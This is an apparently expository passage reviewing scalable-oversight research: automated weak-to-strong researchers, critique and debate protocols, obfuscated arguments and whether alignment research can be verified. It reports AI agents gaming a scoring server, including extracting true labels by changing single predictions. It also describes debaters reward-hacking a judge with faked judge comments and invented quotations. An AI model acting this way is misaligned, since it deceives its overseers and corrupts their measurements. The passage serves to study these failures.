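In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI agents had nearly closed the gap on one version of the task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 look for better ways to train a strong model from a weak one. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, two small open models chosen because each training run takes less than two hours.

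The three tasks each had two possible answers: which of two chat replies people preferred, whether a solution to a mathematics problem was correct, and whether a piece of code was correct. The agents developed their methods on the chat task. Each agent had its own sandbox, and could use a shared forum for findings and a server that accepted predictions and returned a PGR. The researchers removed the true labels from the sandboxes.

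To set a human baseline, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work. One of these trains the student to write critiques that help the teacher. The best of the four reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat task. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The comparison favored the agents. The people adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and put in far more hours. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, so they chose methods by their scores on the same test that produced the final figure. Wen and colleagues concede that this made the test "essentially" a validation set, meaning data for tuning a method rather than judging it. Even so, the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 is too large for lucky choices alone to explain, and the methods are sensible.

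One of them, which scored 0.78, estimates the true label of each chat comparison by weighing the teacher's opinion against the student's:

1. Before any training, ask the strong model which reply is better, using several wordings and both orders of the two replies. Its average answer is a first guess.
2. Estimate how reliable the teacher is on each type of example. The estimate takes into account how confident the teacher is, how steady the strong model's answers are, and whether the two agree. It needs no true labels, because the program looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher actually gave.
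3. Combine the two opinions using Bayes' rule.
4. Train the strong model on the combined labels.
5. Use the trained model's predictions to improve the estimates of the teacher's reliability, work out the labels again, and repeat the cycle once more.

For the third step, suppose the strong model gives reply A an 80% chance of being better, but the teacher picks B. If the teacher is right 60% of the time on such examples, the chance that A is better is (0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 73%, so the method overrules the teacher. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, the chance falls to 31% and the method keeps the teacher's label. Like the confidence loss, this method can favor the student's prediction over the teacher's label, but it also takes into account how often the teacher is right on similar examples.

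Each agent started from a different suggestion, such as looking at the model's internals or reweighting the data. Without different suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that even then their result was almost three times the human one. A fixed workflow also held the agents back. Without one, they tended to try a small experiment before running a large one.

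The researchers then applied two of the best methods to the other tasks, adjusting only their settings. The best one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about twice the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the strong model's guesses before training, which were much worse for code.

In the last trial, the team used the method described above to train Claude Sonnet 4 on judgements of which chat replies were helpful, using Anthropic's production systems. The score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the first step, because the model's preferences between pairs of production replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspect that a better way of asking for these preferences, such as letting the model reason first, might have worked. They tried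 only one method in one form, so the result is weak evidence against the approach as a whole. But it is the only test so far at production scale, and the agents' methods may well depend on quirks of the small models and datasets they were developed on.

The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem:

- On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and had the student choose that answer without consulting the teacher.
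- On code, they wrote tests and ran the programs to see which ones worked. They also worked out which solutions came from the same AI model, and which of these groups contained more correct ones.
- They trained the same method with many random starting points, kept whichever happened to score best, and used it to train the next model.
- They extracted true labels from the scoring server. If an agent changes a single prediction and the PGR goes up, the new answer must be the right one. The agents did this for the five examples they were least sure of.

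None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries, so they don't account for the 0.97. However, some tricks on mathematics and code also worked on the harder test questions that were supposed to expose them. People caught these by reading the methods, which were still simple enough to follow.

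### People in the teacher's place

Researchers run these experiments to learn about people supervising AI, but the comparison is weaker than it looks in several ways. Burns and colleagues describe two of them.

Human errors may be much easier for a student model to copy than a small model's errors. Pretraining data says little about a small model's mistakes, so the student has to learn them from the labels alone. But the data is full of human mistakes. A large model has read thousands of people repeating the same misconceptions in the same words, and it can predict what a typical reviewer would say about a piece of code. If reviewers' labels reflect those misconceptions, predicting the reviewer fits the labels better than giving the true answer, and the student already knows how to do it. The finding that larger students copy fewer errors might then reverse, because larger models are also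 better at predicting people.

The other difference is what the student already knows. People can do most of the language tasks in these experiments and have written about them, so the student had probably seen something close to the right answers in pretraining. No text written by people explains how to judge work that no person can judge. A model might still develop this ability through its own training, but it may be harder to bring out with weak labels. In one encouraging result, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to label pictures for models that had learned from images without any labels or text, and PGR was still between about 0.4 and 0.6. These students could not have read the answers anywhere, although classifying photographs is very different from judging research.

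A third difference may be the hardest to get around, since almost every success above used true labels at some point. PGR cannot be calculated without them. Burns and colleagues used them to compare methods, though they left their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of these comparisons. Uzunoğlu and colleagues needed them to train the filter. The Claude agents used a score computed from true labels to improve from 0.23 to 0.97.

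Li and Cai prove that a developer cannot always determine from unlabelled data, however much she has, whether training on a weaker model's labels will reduce the error. They describe two situations with the same inputs, teachers' labels and resulting students, but different correct answers. Training on the first teacher's labels reduces the error in one situation and increases it in the other.

They also show that a few true labels can be enough to choose well among several teachers. For their linear students, the number needed depends on how many teachers there are and how much they differ, not on the size of the student. A developer who had experts spend weeks on each of a few hundred examples might learn which supervisors to trust and whether weak training was helping, but only if those examples resemble the rest. If the experts can settle only the easier cases, she has to assume that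 a method that worked on those will also work on the cases nobody can settle, and the results on shifted data give her some reason to doubt it.

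## Critique, decomposition and debate as aids to a weak judge

Developers can also try to improve a weak supervisor's judgements before training a model on them. In critique, a model points out flaws in a piece of work. In decomposition, people or models split a hard judgement into parts the supervisor can manage. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. All three use AI systems to help judge the work of AI systems, so the supervisor also has to decide how far to trust that help.

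### One wrong step in 256

Suppose a model writes an argument in 256 steps that a planned dam can survive a severe flood. Step 171 treats a rainfall figure in inches as centimetres, so the argument understates the rainfall and misses that the dam is too weak. The supervisor, a planning official, can check any single step if someone shows her the figures behind it, but she can't follow the whole argument and only has time to check a few steps. Picking steps at random would hardly help, because she would have to check 244 of them to have a 95% chance of including the wrong one.

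A second model acting as a critic could solve the official's problem in minutes. If it reads the argument and reports that step 171 confuses inches with centimetres, she can confirm this in the rainfall table. But critics also report errors that aren't there, and she has to spend time checking each one. If a critic reports nothing, it may have missed an error.

Decomposition splits an argument into steps and has a different person or model check each one. The argument passes if every step does, so nobody has to understand all of it. But if an argument has 256 steps and each checker wrongly rejects a correct step 1% of the time, a correct argument will pass only about 8% of the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, cite a 2020 experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but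 their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed in 2018, applies decomposition to training. Developers train models on smaller tasks that people can judge, then use these models to help people judge a larger task, and so on.

In a debate, one model, usually called Alice, defends a 256-step argument and another, Bob, attacks it. Alice states the argument's result at step 128. Bob accepts this, so the error must be in steps 129 to 256. Alice then states the result at step 192, which Bob disputes, so the error must be in steps 129 to 192. Each exchange halves the range, and after eight exchanges only step 171 is left. The judge checks that step and declares Bob the winner. If Bob had attacked a correct argument, the debate would have ended at a correct step and he would have lost.

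### What debate can do in theory

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training models to win such debates, with a person's verdict as the reward. Their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, telling the truth is the best strategy even for debaters far more capable than the judge.

Their theoretical case replaces the person with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. An algorithm that answers questions alone can decide problems in P. If Alice can show it evidence, it can decide problems in NP, because the evidence can serve as a certificate. If Bob can reply, Alice wins only if she can make a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob says next. Each further exchange adds another condition of this kind:

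there is an x₁ such that for every y₁ there is an x₂ such that for every y₂ … the judge accepts

Here the x's are Alice's statements and the y's are Bob's. If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE. This class contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and is probably much larger.

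Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a dispute about counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six. She has to split the range, and claims four primes from 1 to 8 and three from 9 to 16. Bob disputes the second count. Alice then claims one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16, and Bob again disputes the second count. She claims that one of these two primes is 13 or 14 and the other is 15 or 16. Bob disputes the second claim, so she has to say which number is prime. If she says 15, the judge finds that it is 3 × 5 and Bob wins. The judge has only checked some additions and tested one number. A dispute about the number of primes up to a 100-digit number would take about 330 exchanges.

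The judge needs to read only part of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that, for any problem debate can decide, the number of places in the transcript the judge has to look at grows only logarithmically with the length of the question, so doubling the length adds a roughly fixed number of places.

These results assume that the debaters play optimally with unlimited computing power and that the judge makes no mistakes. For example, a debater defending the true number of primes up to a 100-digit number would have to know the answer, which no real system could work out by any known method. Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and say that only experiments can show whether people judge debates well enough. People may favour the side they already agree with. A debate also follows a single line of argument, whereas many judgements require weighing several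 kinds of evidence together.

"AI Safety via Debate" reports an experiment with pictures of handwritten digits. An honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels to a simple image classifier, which saw only six pixels in total. The classifier identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels and 88.9% from pixels the debaters chose when the liar had to commit to a false answer in advance.

### Flaws that nobody can find

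Around 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported tests of debate with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often construct an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, a problem known as obfuscated arguments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) explain it with prime numbers in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Suppose Alice had claimed that RSA-896 was prime before anyone had factored it. A fast test shows that it isn't, so both debaters know she is wrong. But Alice divides the possible factors into ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains an actual factor. To refute her, Bob has to say which range does, and finding it would take a search as large as the one Weis ran. The example is artificial because the judge could run the fast test too, but similar cases could arise without such a test. Bob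 might know from the failure of similar dams that the conclusion about the new dam is wrong, yet be unable to find the bad step.

If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob can't find a flaw in her argument, Alice can win by lying and hiding the flaw well. If the judge sides with Bob in those cases, he can defeat correct arguments by claiming that they contain a flaw somewhere.

One solution, from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), guarantees that the honest side can win with limited computation. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works.

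Brown-Cohen and colleagues' own solution, first proposed in 2025, changes what Bob has to do. Alice, the prover, still splits her claim into parts. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw and only gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks a part and says whether his estimate is too low or too high. The debate continues with that part, and a person judges the last one. Alice's reward in a round is proportional to

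direction × (outcome − Bob's probability)

where the direction is +1 if she calls the estimate too low and −1 if she calls it too high, and the outcome is 1 if the part is true and 0 if it is false. Until the last round, the outcome comes from Bob's estimates for the smaller parts, so Alice also gains if his estimates are inconsistent.

Suppose Alice's claim has ten parts, one of them is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says this is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing. Bob knows that one part is false, so he can give the whole claim a low probability and win without finding the flaw.

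To protect against false claims, Bob needs more computing power than Alice. The researchers' bound on how much more he needs rises about eightfold with each extra part, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. For a true claim to win, Alice must be able to correctly answer every smaller question her argument raises. Her argument must also be stable, meaning that small errors about the parts seldom change the conclusion. More exactly, if each part is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion must change with probability at most ρε, for some small number ρ.

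For example, suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. The dam argument is less stable because a single wrong step overturns it. If a debate about it halves the steps each time, ρ is 2 at each of the eight levels, and getting a useful training signal could take on the order of 2⁸ = 256 debates, as many as there are steps to check. Alice would do better with an argument that rests on several independent lines of evidence.

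The guarantee applies to averages over many questions, not to every verdict, and it assumes the person's final judgement is correct. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require Lean proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and use prover–estimator debate for the rest. They leave experiments with language models to later work.

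### Early experiments and wider gaps

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) summarises the mixed results of earlier experiments. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own work was harder to critique.

In 2024 Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judge couldn't see. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The advantage shrank when judges could read the text, so it probably came partly from hearing relevant quotations. That year Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested weak judges who could see all the information and found that debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy. Judges did not consistently do better with debate than when answering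 alone.

Oversight also becomes less reliable as the gap in ability grows. Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured this with Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points higher should win about 10 games out of 11. They modelled four games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system, then calculated how well oversight would work through a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. With a total gap of 400 points, the calculated success rate was 51.7% in debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a game of hidden identities), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% in a war game. All four rates fell with stronger systems. The games have different rules, so debate's higher figure is only weak evidence that it is the best form of oversight. Even 51.7% is far too low for a developer who needs oversight to succeed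 at every step in the chain.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues' own experiment, from May 2026, shows when a critic is useful. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. A strong model proposed an answer and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In consultancy, the judge heard only from the proposer. In debate, it also heard from a critic, which agreed or disagreed with the answer and argued for its own view. No model had to defend a position it thought was false, and the researchers hid only the correct answer from the judge.

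The main score, macro-F1, averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything scores badly. The table shows how much debate changed this score compared with consultancy. The last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge had checked the answer itself instead of summarising what it had been told.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater and judge | Change in score | Judge checked for itself, consultancy → debate |
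|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | +1.4 points (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

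Where debate helped, it mainly helped judges recognise wrong answers. The share of wrong answers they approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected about as many correct answers as before. This is valuable in training, where the model is rewarded for wrong answers that the judge approves. The critic typically gave the judge something specific to test, such as an input that made the program fail.

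Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to work, the critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judges checked less once a critic had spoken.

In all five pairs, the stronger model was better at judging answers than at producing them, solving 60–74% of the problems but judging 76–91% of answers correctly. Guessing inflates the second range, since each judgement was a choice between right and wrong. Still, evaluation seems to have been easier than generation even in the pairs where the critic did not help. A developer who wants to know whether a critic will help therefore has to compare how well the critic and the judge evaluate answers, rather than how well the critic evaluates answers and does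 the task itself.

A single critique provided nearly all the benefit. When the researchers left out the later rebuttals, judges in the three successful pairs reached the same verdict 94–99% of the time. On the programming problems, judges given a second independent consultant instead of a critic still did worse than those who saw a debate.

Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, and the researchers found the two conditions by studying these same pairs. Whenever one condition failed, the other did too, so the experiment can't show whether one would be enough. The size of the benefit also depends on the prompt. With a simpler one, the gain for the first pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points. Every task had a definite answer, unlike the work for which developers would most need debate.

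### Help that only makes people agree

Consultancy, where the judge hears the proposer's explanation, can both help and mislead. In Elasky and colleagues' puzzles, it helped judges recognise correct answers but also made them approve more wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues cite a similar result in people. In a fact-checking experiment, a language model's explanations made people more efficient but also led them to accept convincingly wrong answers.

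In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of help. They asked non-experts which of two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological subject was true. One pair concerned whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only explored the idea. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general subject. Every participant then either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy that argued for one of the statements, and then answered again.

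Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Guessing would score 50%, and people were still often wrong after a debate. Combining several people's answers by weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. After a debate, people who were highly confident were more likely to be right.

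Language models gained less from debate. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this fall was not statistically significant. When groups of identical models discussed a question, models in the minority abandoned a right answer more often than they corrected a wrong one.

Help from the model being judged seems to improve accuracy when it leads the judge to something she can check. The model's explanation of why its dam is safe may make the planning official more confident whether or not the dam is safe, but if she asks for the rainfall table behind step 171, she can find out whether that step is right. Zhang and colleagues build their method on this distinction, counting a model's reply as evidence only if the person carries out a check that has a known chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the model says.

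*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative to debate, on the grounds that debate itself encourages persuasion at the expense of honesty. Two models that disagree look for the exact point on which they differ, and either may change its answer. On expert-level questions, weaker judges were right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. But Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason honestly, and they study only questions that at least one model answers correctly at the start. If both models settle on the same wrong answer, the judge will usually accept it. The method is therefore better suited to guarding against honest mistakes than against deception.

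### Training with a critic

A critic that helps a judge in a single test may not help for long in training, where models can learn to exploit the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The same model wrote a solution as Alice and a short critique as Bob. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she received a reward of 0.75 and Bob received 0.25. The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

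Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. She added comments made to look as if they came from the judge or Bob, and by 60% of the way through training nearly all her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge remained reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy held up. Her accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the true answers. The stability matters more than the two-point gain, which is small, because a developer without the true answers would not know when to stop training.

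Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early experiments with no word limit, he won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited critiques to 50–150 words. When they weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem. Letting Alice reply made up for much of the judge's weakness. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics had not been trained to win.

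Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the critic. Their word limit prevented this, but it could also stop an honest critic from explaining a subtle error. Debate also needed more training steps to reach its best accuracy, partly because only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems.

These difficulties may help explain why *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no frontier laboratory using such protocols in production as of October 2026. Kenton and colleagues' work comes closest, since a frontier laboratory trained one of its own models through debate, but they describe it as an early step and tested it only on mathematics. Laboratories do not publish all their training methods, so one could be using debate or trained critics without having said so.

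## Whether alignment research can be evaluated

One plan for alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people want, is to have AI systems do it and people check it. This plan depends more than any other on evaluation being easier than generation. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, that would try to align superintelligent AI within four years. In AXRP's podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike discusses the team's plan to build a trustworthy AI researcher about as good as a human one and use it to solve the rest of the alignment problem.

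Leike had proposed this a year earlier in *A minimal viable product for alignment* (2022), borrowing a business term for the simplest version of a product that is already useful. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, he explains why such a researcher should be easier to make safe than a general-purpose system. It could work without internet access, long-term memory or goals of its own. It wouldn't have to report every flaw it detected in a proposal if people had another way to find them. But its research would shape the next generation of AI systems, so a power-seeking model could use that research to gain power.

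The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that using AI to help with alignment research is at least as promising as relying on people alone. If people could align a superintelligence by themselves, they could also build an aligned AI researcher, which is no harder, and then use its help to align the superintelligence. The AI researcher might also succeed where people alone would fail. Carlsmith still considers failure "unfortunately plausible", and one of his main worries is that people won't be able to judge the research.

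### What peer review shows

Leike's main evidence that people can evaluate alignment research comes from the NeurIPS conference, where two committees agreed on 77% of papers after about 12 hours of reviewing per paper. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the conference's experiments less favourably, reporting that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been run again.

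Both descriptions can be true. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers and disagree about 23% of them, then the second committee rejects nearly half of the papers the first accepts (11.5% of all papers). A second committee choosing at random would have rejected three-quarters of them, so reviewers do recognise something, but not reliably.

Leike adds that committees agreed 94% of the time on accepting papers rated highly enough for a talk or a spotlight. It is unclear whether this figure includes papers that neither committee rated so highly. If it does, it means little, because two committees that each gave the rating to a random 3% of papers would also agree about 94% of the time.

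His other argument, which doesn't depend on peer review, is that human researchers would also be in trouble if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce. Someone who solved alignment couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find its own solution.

In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one participant replied that people who judge human research also rely on the author's good intentions. A human proposal may contain honest mistakes, but its author is unlikely to have designed it to look safe when it isn't. Reviewers can't assume this about an AI system. Leike's argument therefore shows that the field can't make progress unless people can evaluate research by well-meaning authors, but not that they could evaluate research by an author who might be trying to fool them.

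### Too easily convinced

Another participant thought people would find it too easy, rather than too hard, to convince each other. Informal arguments often look good but contain hidden flaws. Turning them into mathematics helps less than one might hope, because someone still has to argue informally that the formal concepts match the ones people care about. The participant pointed to the history of philosophy and cryptography.

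AES, for example, is a widely used encryption method that experts consider secure, though nobody can prove that it is. The participant guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that had gone into learning to recognise a good method, which included discovering the kinds of attack such a method must withstand.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop both RLHF and debate, had no doubt that recognising a good encryption method is easier than inventing one. He said the same about recognising an attack or a good argument that a formal definition is inadequate. People often misjudge such things, but that doesn't make judging as hard as inventing.

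Christiano and his opponent were partly counting different kinds of work. Christiano compared the effort of judging one method with the effort of inventing one, whereas his opponent also counted the decades cryptographers spent learning what to look for. Alignment is a much younger field, so people who want to judge an AI system's proposals may first have to do a lot of research themselves, or get AI to help with that too.

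John Wentworth objected that developers who select strategies that look promising to a reviewer also select strategies that fool the reviewer. Another participant illustrated this with made-up numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would strike a reviewer as promising alignment proposals and 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, a promising document chosen at random has a one in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being correct, and choosing the most promising-looking ones won't help.

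Christiano replied that this argument applies equally to human authors, yet human research does not consist almost entirely of persuasive nonsense. Researchers who are trying to solve a problem don't choose at random among the documents that would impress a reviewer. Wentworth answered that a human author can observe her own reasoning and doesn't have to rely on how the finished document looks. An AI system may reason so differently from people that faking a line of argument they can follow would be easier for it than using one.

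We can therefore learn little about a model that is trying to do good research by counting documents. Counting is more useful as a warning about a model trained only to win approval, but even then the result depends on whether good research or persuasive nonsense is easier to learn.

Christiano thinks that whether it is easier to fool evaluators or to do good work depends on how thorough the evaluation is. In a short evaluation, fooling people is obviously easier. In a long one, with well-informed critics pointing out holes, he expects doing good work to quickly become easier, at least for some kinds of work. The experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which reviewers had only minutes per answer, is consistent with his view of short evaluations. Long evaluations are harder to use in training, because a developer needs thousands of judgements and can make only a few of them long.

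Leike made a narrower claim in the same discussion than his slogan suggests. He was optimistic that, with AI assistance, people will be better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. He thought that people without assistance would probably accept some bad proposals. Rejecting good ones would matter less, since a model can always produce more.

### Wentworth's refrigerator

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth (2024) traces most of his disagreements with Christiano about AI to whether solutions are generally easy to verify. He thinks Christiano believes they are. Wentworth expects that if he researched almost any object in his house, such as his refrigerator or desk chair, he would find flaws that make his life worse and would have been worth paying to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix these flaws because buyers don't notice them. He expects people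 who delegate alignment research to AI to get similar results, because they don't fully understand what they want or know what to pay attention to.

Christiano didn't reply, but several other people said that Wentworth had misdescribed Christiano's view. One, who shares that view, pointed out that Christiano claims verification is *easier* than generation, not that it is easy. A hidden flaw in a refrigerator counts against that claim only if building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaw. Another person said that Christiano isn't bad at hiring, because he recognises how hard it is to verify whether someone is good at a job.

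These replies answer the example but not Wentworth's main worry. A refrigerator with a hidden flaw still keeps food cold, but he argues that with a sufficiently powerful AI system, delegation fails if people's survival depends on even one property that nobody can verify. His candidates include whether the system is strategically deceptive, whether it will build another AI, and whether it applies ideas like "human" and "dead" to new situations as people would. A developer can make a lot of progress if evaluation is merely easier than generation, but deciding whether to switch on such a system requires a correct evaluation.

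One critic responded that developers could learn from the kinds of deception they can detect. If a training method often produces models that deceive in simple ways, developers can stop using it until they understand it better. This would help if simple and advanced deception have the same causes, but it wouldn't reveal a kind of deception that appears only in more capable systems.

Another reply was that delegating alignment research to AI makes sense no matter how hard the work is to verify. Suppose AI systems become twice as smart as people, and someone has to align successors twice as smart again. If the existing systems are misaligned, more research by people alone probably won't change much, and if they are aligned, their help must improve the odds. This reply assumes that developers will build the successors regardless. If they could stop, not knowing whether the existing systems are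 aligned would be a good reason to do so. Wentworth's position is less absolute than his tone, since he thinks there is a significant chance that AI could successfully do most alignment work.

### Three kinds of alignment research

Both sides talk about alignment research as if all of it were equally hard to judge. In the 2022 discussion, Christiano had already placed the field somewhere between mathematics and subjects where everything rests on complicated judgements, with large differences within it. Carlsmith divides it according to how people can check the work:

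- **Empirical research** tests claims by experiment, such as whether a training method makes a model lie less.
- **Formal research** proves theorems, such as the guarantees for prover–estimator debate.
- **Conceptual research** asks questions that neither experiments nor proofs can settle at present. One is whether a model that is honest in every test would stay honest if it had the chance to seize power.

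People check conceptual research mainly by thinking about it, which Carlsmith considers a comparatively weak method. Leike concedes that researchers largely disagree about whether a given piece of conceptual work is real progress.

Many projects combine all three. A computer could check the theorem about prover–estimator debate, and experiments could measure how often real arguments have the stability the theorem requires. Whether a system trained through this kind of debate would be safe to rely on is partly a conceptual question.

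Carlsmith proposes to use the two kinds that are easier to check to make the third more manageable:

1. AI systems do a very large amount of empirical and formal research, and people check it.
2. Some of this research improves the methods for judging AI systems and their work, such as debate, reading a model's internal activity and predicting how training will generalise.
3. People use the improved methods to judge conceptual research by AI systems.

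The last step can work even if nobody can follow every conceptual argument, because people can also judge the process that produced the arguments. Carlsmith gives the example of a string theory textbook. A reader who can't check the physics may still have good reason to trust the professors who wrote it. Experiments might likewise show that a certain way of training AIs to do research makes them honest and careful.

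The first step has the most support, since people have a good record of judging ordinary science. Carlsmith also points out that companies will face similar evaluation problems when they automate other research, so they will spend heavily on solving them. But those solutions may come too late or may not be reliable enough for alignment, where a mistake could do more harm.

To improve a method for judging work, researchers have to measure how often its judgments are right, which requires questions with known answers. Such questions are plentiful in mathematics and programming but scarce in conceptual alignment research. Researchers could test AI critics on old proposals whose flaws experts found later, such as the early debate protocols, which failed against obfuscated arguments. The critics' training data would have to exclude discussion of those flaws, and the few old cases available might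 not resemble new ones.

The step from there to conceptual research is the least certain. Judges and students that do well on one kind of question can do badly on another, as the experiments with shifted data showed. Wentworth thinks evaluation is easy in mathematics and physics because those fields have exact concepts, which alignment still lacks. Christiano answers that people can recognise a good exact concept more easily than they can invent one. If so, AI systems could propose definitions, but people would still have to judge them by thinking.

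### Automated researchers on ten alignment failures

The best evidence for the first step comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), which Anthropic published in August 2026. It follows the company's earlier experiment on training a strong model with a weaker model's labels. In the new study, AI agents worked on ten known problems, including deception, flattery, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and revealing private information.

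Each problem had three to five public benchmarks and a small open model, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, that did poorly on them. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip. On each benchmark, a method's score was

share of the gap closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

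A model that goes from 60% to 90% has closed 75% of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the results across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. An agent that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks but made no progress on a third would therefore score zero.

The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the problem, according to Anthropic's summary. For all ten problems, the leading method improved the model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also reduced the problem in almost every case in simulated conversations run with Petri, an auditing tool in which one model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

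For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the problems. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, and six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But the people submitted an idea and never saw how well it worked, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

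The benchmarks can miss sizable drops in capability. Anthropic wrote in its summary that the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", but the full report has evidence against this. The models became worse at following detailed instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within its margin of error, so each method passed the check, which could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. If training had no effect on this ability, all ten scores would fall by chance only about once in a thousand times. Some of the ten share a starting measurement, which makes a coincidence more likely than that, but a real decline is still the better explanation.

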